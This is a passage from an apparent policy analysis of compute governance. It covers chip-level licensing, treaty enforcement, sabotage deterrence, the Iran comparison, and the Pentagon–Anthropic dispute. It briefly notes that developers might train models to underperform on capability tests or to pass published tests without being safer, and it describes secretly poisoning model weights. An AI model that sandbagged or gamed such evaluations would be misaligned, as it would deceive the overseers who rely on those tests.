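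The allowance in an offline licence doesn't show how the owner is using the chip. An owner with valid renewals for 32,000 chips could use them to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. With offline licensing, the authority can stop stolen chips from working and punish an owner who refuses inspection, but it still needs another way to find out about a forbidden training run.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

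In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which they call a guarantee processor. All data going in or out of the AI chip would pass through this second processor, which could check the work the chip was doing.

Guarantee processors on many chips could communicate securely and add up their records. They could then certify, without revealing the code, the data or the exact figure, that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a large run that has no valid licence, or by requiring a test for dangerous capabilities at set points during training. This would make it physically hard to complete a training run without approval. But Petrie and colleagues accept that a developer might deliberately train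 a model to do badly on the test.

The rules could change as the technology did. Each guarantee processor might have to install an update every three months, and would block its chip from working if it didn't. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Some of the parts already exist:

| Function | What current chips offer | What needs new hardware |
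|---|---|---|
| **Proving location** | Secret keys that could sign a timed reply | Better protection against someone extracting the key |
| **Offline licensing** | Security features that could support a basic version through an update | A counter that withstands physical attack |
| **Checking or limiting a training run** | Encryption and some ability to verify what software is running | A guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure |

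Offline licensing is the closest to use. In a 2024 design, James Petrie argued that some existing chips could support it within a year through new firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary features. The full device that Petrie and colleagues propose is further away. They are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which advocates such tools for an international pause, also says that mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready to deploy.

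### Objections to controls inside the chip

An owner who has the chip in a private building can take as long as necessary to attack it. Supporters reply that a physical attack has to succeed on thousands of chips and might destroy each one. But having to repeat the attack is an obstacle only if each attack is expensive. An attack that cost $5,000 for a $25,000 chip would add 20% to the price, and Chinese buyers already pay 50% to 100% extra. A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because an attacker could use it on every chip at almost no cost. The manufacturer could release an update to fix the flaw, but a smuggler wouldn't install it.

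Someone could also steal the authority's secret key and sign unlimited renewals. In 2022 hackers stole two of the certificates that Nvidia used to sign its software, and criminals soon used them to make malicious programs look genuine. The authority could reduce the risk by splitting the key among five offices and requiring three of them to sign each renewal. It could also replace the key regularly, but a chip that had not yet switched to the new key would still accept renewals forged with the old one.

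Roughly 20 million AI chips already exist. Some could receive new firmware, but an owner who wanted to escape control would refuse it. If the world's computing power doubled every year, these chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years, but they would still be enough for hundreds of training runs of 10^26 operations. Officials would still need registries and inspections for these chips.

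The most serious objection is that whoever signs the renewals could shut down a rival company, a newspaper's computers or another country's hospitals by not signing. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several states could share control, so that no government could change the rules alone. They also propose making the design public and preventing any later update from blocking certain kinds of work. These safeguards would limit abuse but slow the response to a new danger. If every state had a veto, one that was secretly training a forbidden model could block the rule that would stop it.

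China has already shown how foreign buyers might react to chips with built-in controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including that the chips could be tracked or switched off remotely. Nvidia denied building in any such feature and argued publicly that a "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers. Buyers who distrust such controls can choose a slower chip without them. The Forum post puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60% of an H100's performance, but Huawei plans to release a chip that performs close to the H200 at the end of 2027.

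## Enforcing limits on developers in other countries

A state's police and inspectors normally have power only on its own territory. No American court can order a Chinese developer to apply for a training approval, and China can refuse chips with built-in controls and make its own. If one country requires approval for large training runs, a developer may choose to train in a country that doesn't.

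Developers can move training more easily than most data-centre work. A chatbot responds faster when it runs near its users, but a model in training has no users, so it can be trained wherever there are chips and electricity. The developer can then send the weights home over the internet. Software companies have moved work abroad to avoid regulation before. In 1999 RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary that could write strong encryption there and sell it worldwide without an American export licence.

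A frontier developer would find this harder because it needs tens of thousands of chips as well as programmers. Its home government can also regulate what it does abroad. Since 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has forbidden American companies to bribe foreign officials anywhere in the world, and a licensing law could likewise cover any training run that an American company controls. Congress would have to state explicitly that the law applies abroad, because American courts otherwise presume that a statute applies only inside the country. The company's founders could still leave and start a foreign firm, although they might need an export licence to take controlled weights with them.

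Such a law would deal with most relocation but not with foreign rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

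### Market access, chips and sanctions

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. An American developer that trains its models in the United States therefore has to answer the AI Office's questions if it wants to sell them in the EU.

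A foreign developer can choose not to sell in the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. The value of the market limits what the EU can demand. A developer that makes $10 billion a year in Europe will accept tests that cost $100 million, but it won't give up a training run from which it expects to earn $50 billion.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out two other gaps in the AI Act. The Act exempts military AI, and it can keep a dangerous model off the European market but can't prevent a company from developing it elsewhere. The paper also called enforcement against American companies weak, but it was written in March 2025, before the AI Office could fine anyone.

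Denying chips affects development itself, including by companies and armies that sell nothing abroad. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes turning today's export controls into a general bargain in which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would work well against relocation, because a country that let developers escape regulation would lose the chips they needed. It would do much less against China, which makes its own chips, or against a country that already has enough of them. Belfield accepts that the case for this bargain would weaken if developers learned to train models across scattered sites or needed far less computing power.

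Sanctions can hurt a developer that already has its chips. The United States can freeze the developer's assets, forbid Americans to deal with it and punish foreign banks that handle its payments. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. After a penalty that large, few international banks would risk handling a sanctioned developer's payments.

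A government that accepts hardship can hold out against economic pressure. North Korea has built up a nuclear arsenal despite being under UN sanctions since 2006. A country with a large economy can also retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs in April 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for cars and weapons.

### Four proposed limits on training

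Unlike these measures, a treaty can give officials a right to inspect a foreign data centre, because a government that joins it agrees to let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten found four detailed proposals for international agreements that also set a limit on training compute. One is *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, which Aguirre describes as the more centralised plan because it would put all frontier development under a single international body.

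| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Approval or monitoring from | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scher and colleagues** | 10^24 operations | 10^22 | Inspections and sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
| **Al Ramiah and colleagues** | 10^25 | Not specified | Limits built into chips, export controls, seizures and fines |
| **Miotti and colleagues** | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licences, inspectors and remote shutdown of chips |
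| **Aguirre** | 10^27 | 10^25 | Remote permission for large clusters, and export controls on countries that don't join |

The limits differ by a factor of 1,000. A 90-day training run at the lowest limit would need about 320 H100s, and one at the highest about 320,000. The 10^25 figure is also less firm than it appears in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten count it as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

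Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the model is dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. Their limit is below the roughly 4 x 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using that model but could not train another on the same scale.

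No model had reached Aguirre's limit when he proposed it. The limit would not have stopped most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, which used less than a tenth of it. But he counts compute more strictly than California does. A distilled model's total includes the compute that went into the larger model it learned from, so a developer could not get under the limit by distillation. He would also cap an AI system's running speed at 10^20 operations a second, about what 250,000 H100s can do.

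The proposals also differ in when they enforce the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare preventive enforcement to an employer withholding tax from wages, and reactive enforcement to the tax office collecting unpaid tax later. Prevention matters more across borders, because a state can rarely collect a fine from a foreign developer that has no assets within its reach. A control that stops a chip from being used in an oversized run works the same way in every country, at least until someone defeats it.

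Aguirre proposes that the American government act before any treaty exists. It would ask companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips to stop all training runs above 10^27 operations. It would also tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they refused to take similar steps. This would give them a reason to join, but one important country could end the pause by refusing.

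Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, members could make and own AI chips under supervision "without a protective response from other states", which the draft's commentary calls a positive incentive to join. By Nozick's test it is a threat, because countries today expect to buy chips without anyone attacking them, and a country that stayed out would lose that security.

### How one draft treaty would handle a violation

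Scher and colleagues wrote out the full text of their agreement. Suppose American intelligence suspects that a member country is hiding 5,000 chips in a warehouse. The case would go through these steps:

1. **Detection.** The United States passes its evidence to the treaty's technical body. An engineer at the warehouse could also report the site, and member countries would offer the engineer's family asylum.
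2. **Clarification.** The United States notifies the suspected government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
3. **Inspection.** If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, the country has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials can watch it and search vehicles that leave.
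4. **Finding.** If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the country give up the chips or call for sanctions.
5. **Protective action.** If milder measures fail or there is no time for them, any member with credible evidence can sabotage the site, seize the chips or bomb the building. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

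This is very fast for diplomacy. But even if the council decided immediately, six days could pass before inspectors got in. In that time, 5,000 H100s can perform about 10^24 operations, so the warehouse could reach the treaty's limit before the inspection began.

The council's voting rule is a bigger weakness. An inspection needs consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China this power because no agreement could work without both countries. But a member can take protective action without the council's approval. If China vetoed an inspection of a Chinese site, the treaty would still allow the United States to attack the site, but the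 United States would have lost the best peaceful way of finding out whether an attack was necessary.

### The argument over military strikes

The best-known call for such strikes is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a March 2023 article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Scher and colleagues work. He argued that superhuman AI built with anything like current knowledge would kill everyone, and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

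Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. Yudkowsky would not accept that the danger is hypothetical, so much of the dispute is about probabilities. In a forum discussion of his article, one reader put the risk of ruin from AI at about 1% and thought his proposals would be deranged at that level, but that everyone would support them at 50%. Another replied that even 1% of eight billion people is 80 million.

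But the case for a strike also depends on how much it would reduce the danger from AI and how likely it is to start a war. Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills five billion people, which amounts to an expected 250 million deaths. To save more than that number of people alive today, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than about three percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a smaller reduction, since humanity would probably survive a nuclear war. A strike that only delayed the project for a year might not lower the chance of extinction by much, even if Yudkowsky is right about the danger.

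Scher and colleagues argue that their treaty should include force as a deterrent. A country that expects to benefit from superintelligence will not stop building it just because others call it dangerous, but it might stop if it expects to lose its data centre to an attack. They also think a written rule is safer than an unspoken threat because it can restrict when states attack. Their draft forbids using an attack as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government.

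A country that never signed has not accepted any of this. The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence could arrive too quickly for states to wait until they are attacked. The Security Council rejected a similar argument in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that the attack delayed one route to a bomb but led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme with much more support from its leaders. A country whose data centre was bombed might similarly build the next one in secret.

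### Deterrence by sabotage

Yudkowsky wants states to use force to back up an agreed ban. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. It argues that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals, whether it lost control of the system or used it to dominate them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would have little reason to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

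The rivals would start with spying. They could then secretly corrupt a project's data or weights so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first with malware and then with missiles, although Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

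They reject a voluntary pause because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also deny advocating attacks. They say they are describing a situation that major powers already face, as Cold War strategists did in analysing nuclear deterrence, and suggesting ways to make it more stable.

Secrecy makes sabotage less provocative but also less of a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives saboteurs cover. But a developer that blames a bug will fix it and carry on. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want every power to make its readiness to sabotage widely known, even if it hides particular operations. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Stuxnet, malicious code reportedly written by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's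 uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, a state could deter them only by escalating to threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, which is for states to improve their cyberattacks, agree not to fortify data centres, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. However, an agreement not to fortify would be hard to keep, because companies also have to protect their model weights from ordinary thieves.

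A state could also attack the wrong site. Suppose that 5 of the world's 500 largest data centres are breaking the rules, and that intelligence agencies flag 90% of the guilty sites and 5% of the innocent ones. They would flag four or five guilty sites and about 25 innocent ones, so only about 15% of flagged sites would be guilty. An attack on an innocent site could cut off hospitals and banks. To avoid this, both proposals would have inspectors check a site before anyone attacks it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. This is plausible for declared sites, but inspectors would have to find a hidden site before they could check it.

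MAIM could also encourage a state to strike first. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because a country hit by a surprise attack can still fire missiles from its submarines, so the attacker gains little by going first. An AI project has no such protection. A state that expected a rival to disable its data centres might disable the rival's first, especially if it thought the rival was months from superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that fear of a rival's sudden rise can tempt states into preventive attacks, as when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They reply that nuclear deterrence would still restrain both sides, and that openness about data centres would leave each with less to fear. The first argument is stronger, but if nuclear weapons give both countries a good reason not to bomb each other's data centres, they also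 make the threat to do so less credible.

### What Iran shows about the nuclear comparison

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, and Iran is a good test of how inspections and sanctions work together. Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After Iran's secret plant at Natanz became public in 2002, IAEA inspectors discovered years of undeclared nuclear work. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks followed.

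In 2015 Iran agreed to give up about 98% of its enriched uranium and run far fewer centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that this increased the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. Iran then began to exceed the limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

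Inspections and sanctions won real limits on Iran's nuclear programme, but slowly. The first UN sanctions came four years after the Natanz site was exposed, and the nuclear deal took another nine. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then on the same timetable a training run that took 32,000 chips when the violation came to light would take only about 400 by the time sanctions began.

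Nuclear inspectors also have something physical to look for. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cotton swab, and a bomb needs a minimum amount of it, which the IAEA puts at roughly 25 kilograms. A trained model leaves no such trace, and a copy of its weights can survive even if the data centre is destroyed. Training also has no fixed minimum of computing, since better data and algorithms keep lowering the amount needed, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out.

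For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, including work on more efficient training and on spreading a run across many sites. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview these people and track where they work. They could also pay them to do something else, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers working on a different approach to AI, with ordinary computers, might escape notice.

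In one respect, AI is easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield found that each dual-use good on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A small group of governments could therefore cut off new AI chips more completely than they ever cut off nuclear equipment.

But Iran was much weaker than the countries that pressured it, several of which kept nuclear weapons of their own. A limit on frontier AI would have to bind the United States and China, and nobody can sanction either of them as the world sanctioned Iran. Aguirre accepts that major powers have rarely been stopped from developing a technology they strongly wanted. His plan depends on both countries deciding, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. Inspections would then assure each that the other was keeping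 to its decision.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding limit on training by early December 2026. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. That September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Its domestic policy in 2026 has also been formally voluntary, apart from the export controls it briefly used against Anthropic. The United States does impose binding limits on other countries' access to chips, but it presents them as a way to stay ahead of China, which gives the Chinese government little reason to treat them as a safety measure.

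China has been more open to international rules in principle. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan supports shared safety standards but doesn't limit training, and neither does China's domestic permission system for public chatbots.

The United States and China have made one small agreement on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give anything up or accept inspections. Scher and colleagues suggest building towards their treaty in stages, beginning with similar confidence-building steps and more openness about each side's AI projects. The hardest stage would require each government to admit the other's inspectors to data centres that it regards as a source of national power.

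## Limiting the government's power over approvals

An official who can withhold approval for a model can also demand something unrelated to safety, such as friendlier answers about the president or an end to public criticism. A developer that expects to lose $200 million from a six-week delay has reason to give up almost that much to avoid it. The official doesn't need to make a threat, because the developer's application can always be made to take longer.

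The danger that a government will use its power over approvals to make improper demands is the reverse of companies capturing their regulator. It also closely matches Harry Frankfurt's exception for a proposer who has someone in his power, because the developer can't get approval anywhere else, a refusal would seriously harm it, and the demand is improper.

No American official yet has formal power to approve frontier models. The best evidence of how officials might use that power comes from a dispute over a military contract.

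### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible.

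The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

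Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

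The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court:

| | 2011 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What that party might do** | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Acts that include "manipulating" a product so that it fails to work |
| **Court** | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
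| **Ruling** | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to restrict military operations beyond what the law required, and that it could alter the model's weights and safeguards. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael feared that the company might disable its software.

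A commander has good reason to avoid a supplier that might object halfway through an operation. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates.

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that Anthropic can't change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. During the case, the government stopped disputing this and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version, but any AI supplier could do that. Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in that officials did not trust it, and Lin concluded that this was mainly because it had criticised them in public. She ruled that they had illegally retaliated against its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government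 conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't use an old version indefinitely. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it had refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law's term "manipulate" should cover only deceptive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

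The designation under the 2018 law is still in force. It lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

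The Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch to another. If the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude, there would be little evidence of abuse. Hegseth's order to contractors is much harder to defend, because cutting off Anthropic's unrelated civilian business did nothing to protect military systems. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. An official who controlled approvals could threaten a similar loss without stretching a procurement law beyond its purpose.

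### When a request counts as coercion

Officials can also pressure a company without issuing an order. American courts have developed a test for such pressure in free speech cases.

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable books. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their "cooperation", and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It also sent the lists to the police, and an officer visited one distributor to ask what he had done about them. The distributor stopped selling the books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court called this informal censorship and held it unconstitutional, even though the commission had never punished anyone. Some of the books were not legally obscene, and FIRE's *Bantam Books, Inc., et al. v. Sullivan et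 al* notes that no judge supervised the commission's notices before or after it sent them.

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in their unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. This would be so even though some of the NRA's insurance was illegal and her proposal could be seen as an offer of leniency instead of a threat, so Nozick's distinction between threats and offers matters less in court than in philosophy.

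Under *Vullo*, a challenger must show that an official's conduct "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" and was meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts usually consider the official's authority, the wording of the message, the recipient's reaction and any mention of consequences. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that these factors are only "guideposts", as SCOTUSblog reports.

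The government's request that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 meets parts of this test. The Commerce Department plainly had power over developers, as its letter to Anthropic had just shown. OpenAI complied, though Sam Altman was publicly unhappy. But *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that he had also said Trump's June order on early access "gets the balance right". OpenAI may therefore have been fairly willing. Outsiders can't judge the request's wording because officials have not published what they told the company.

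The speech requirement is the hardest to meet. If officials wanted time to repair software that GPT-5.6 could help people attack, they were not objecting to anything in the model's output or the company's statements. No court has decided whether releasing a hosted model is speech. A developer would have a much stronger case if officials delayed its model until they liked its answers about a political dispute. A request can therefore coerce a developer in Nozick's sense without violating the First Amendment.

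It is also unclear who would sue. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next launch may prefer to wait a few weeks. Its customers could try, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected a similar case because social media users had not shown that government pressure caused platforms to remove their posts. Even a developer that won might get no money. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because earlier cases had not made it clear enough that her conduct was illegal.

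The government can also apply pressure through its contracts. Tillipman explains that an agency can require its suppliers to take part in the voluntary testing framework, or score them higher if they do. Contract requirements may also reach a developer that sells nothing to the government. For example, the Energy Department has a clause on "unbiased" AI that binds subcontractors at every level, so a company that builds a federal service on someone else's model has to pass the requirement on to the model's developer. The developer could rely on *Vullo* only if it could show that the government was using the clause to suppress speech.

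### The case for speed and secrecy

Strict limits on officials could be dangerous in an emergency. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign army is using a jailbroken American model to hack into hospitals. If the government has to warn the developer, publish its evidence and wait for a hearing, the attack continues for days. The evidence may reveal how the agency spies on that army, and a published notice could teach other attackers the jailbreak before the developer has fixed the flaw.

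Published standards carry a similar risk. If a developer knows exactly which questions the government will ask, it can train a model to pass without making it safer. An attacker who knows what the tests leave out can work out which weaknesses are likely to remain. Judges may also be poor at weighing such dangers. When the Washington court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation in April, it weighed a contained financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

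This is a good argument for letting officials act first and explain themselves fully later, but a weaker one for letting them never explain. Tillipman would keep the contents of a test secret, but not the standard the government applies. For example, a government can announce that it will block models that substantially help novices attack power grids, while keeping secret the attacks it uses to test them. Judges can read classified evidence in private, as a special American court has done for surveillance requests since the late 1970s.

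Officials can also invoke secrecy when they don't need it. In the California case, the government defended its failure to warn Anthropic by citing a law that lets it withhold sensitive information, but then filed its entire record on the court's public website.

### What each safeguard prevents and costs

Most safeguards cost little time in an emergency if officials can complete them after the order takes effect:

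| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Delay before an urgent order |
|---|---|---|
| **Statutory criteria** | Demands unrelated to safety | None, because Congress sets them beforehand |
| **Written reasons** | Inventing a justification afterwards | An hour or two for a short version |
| **Time limits** | Keeping a model offline as leverage | None |
| **Independent testing** | Acting on a false or convenient claim | Days, or none if a full test can follow |
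| **Prompt court review** | Using a weak legal power because nobody can afford to wait | None if the order stays in force meanwhile |
| **Reports to the legislature** | Hiding a pattern of misuse | None if they come afterwards |
| **Equal treatment of competitors** | Punishing a critic or helping a favourite | None if officials test rivals afterwards |

How well statutory criteria restrain officials depends on their wording. Anthropic lost under a law that covers manipulation by "any person" and won under a narrower one that requires an adversary. The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. A licensing law that let officials refuse any model that posed "a risk to national security" would restrain them very little. A precise list might omit a danger nobody has foreseen, so Congress could add a general ground for such cases, with a much shorter time limit.

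Written reasons helped Lin to see what had happened. Michael dated his memo one working day after Hegseth had publicly announced the result. The 2011 law also required Hegseth to find that no milder measure was available. He said none was, but the record contained no discussion of any. Reasons would be more useful if the law made officials name at least one milder measure and explain why it would fail.

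An independent risk assessment would have helped too. Under the Pentagon's rules, the assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Anthropic could probably have corrected his main technical claim within a day if anyone had shown it the memo.

Court review was too slow to protect a product with a short life. Anthropic went to both courts on 9 March. Lin blocked the government's measures after 17 days, almost as long as Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June. The Washington court took 30 days to refuse a temporary halt and 200 days to reach a decision. The two courts also disagreed about when officials can act before hearing from the company. Lin required evidence of a specific urgent need, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money before a freeze. The Washington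 court accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and thought Anthropic's chance to respond afterwards was enough. Legislators could settle this by defining urgency in the statute.

Reports to the legislature seem to be the weakest safeguard. The law required Hegseth to discuss milder measures in his reports to congressional committees, but he sent six identical letters that omitted this discussion. The government later argued that Congress had not asked for more. In June four members of Congress wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask who would decide when to restore Anthropic's models, and by what criteria. They could request a reply within eight days but not compel one. A statute could make an order lapse if the report on it is late or incomplete.

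The same letter asked whether other public models had the capability that worried Lutnick, and whether his department had tested them all against the same standard. These questions are a good check for favouritism, but officials needn't always treat models with similar capabilities identically. Two models may be equally good at hacking while only one has safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking with it.

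### An illustrative emergency order

American aviation law already combines fast enforcement with quick review. The Federal Aviation Administration can revoke an airline's certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review that finding. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60.

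Congress could write a similar power for AI models. The version below is only an illustration, and the last column marks choices on which reasonable people differ:

| Part of the order | Illustrative rule | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Who issues it** | The Commerce Secretary, with the written agreement of the head of the government's AI testing centre | Whether the second signature should come from a civilian agency, an intelligence agency or nobody |
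| **Grounds** | The model gives substantial help with a cyberattack on essential services or a biological weapon, or its developer has lost control of it, and serious harm is likely within 14 days | How likely the harm must be, and whether to allow unlisted dangers |
| **Evidence** | A test that government staff have repeated, or intelligence that a judge can read in private | Whether intelligence alone is enough |
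| **Scope** | The narrowest measure that would work, starting with the dangerous feature | Whether officials have time to try a narrow measure first |
| **Notice** | Two hours to respond, unless the warning itself would increase the danger; full reasons within 48 hours | Whether a hearing must come first |
| **Duration** | Seven days, then up to 14 more if a judge agrees | Whether the order should expire if the danger has not |
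| **Appeal** | A hearing within 72 hours, with the burden of proof on the government | Whether the model stays offline during the appeal |
| **Competitors** | The same test on comparable models within seven days, and the same order or a published explanation | How to decide which models are comparable |
| **Reporting** | A full report to congressional committees within seven days and a public summary within 30 | How much to publish |

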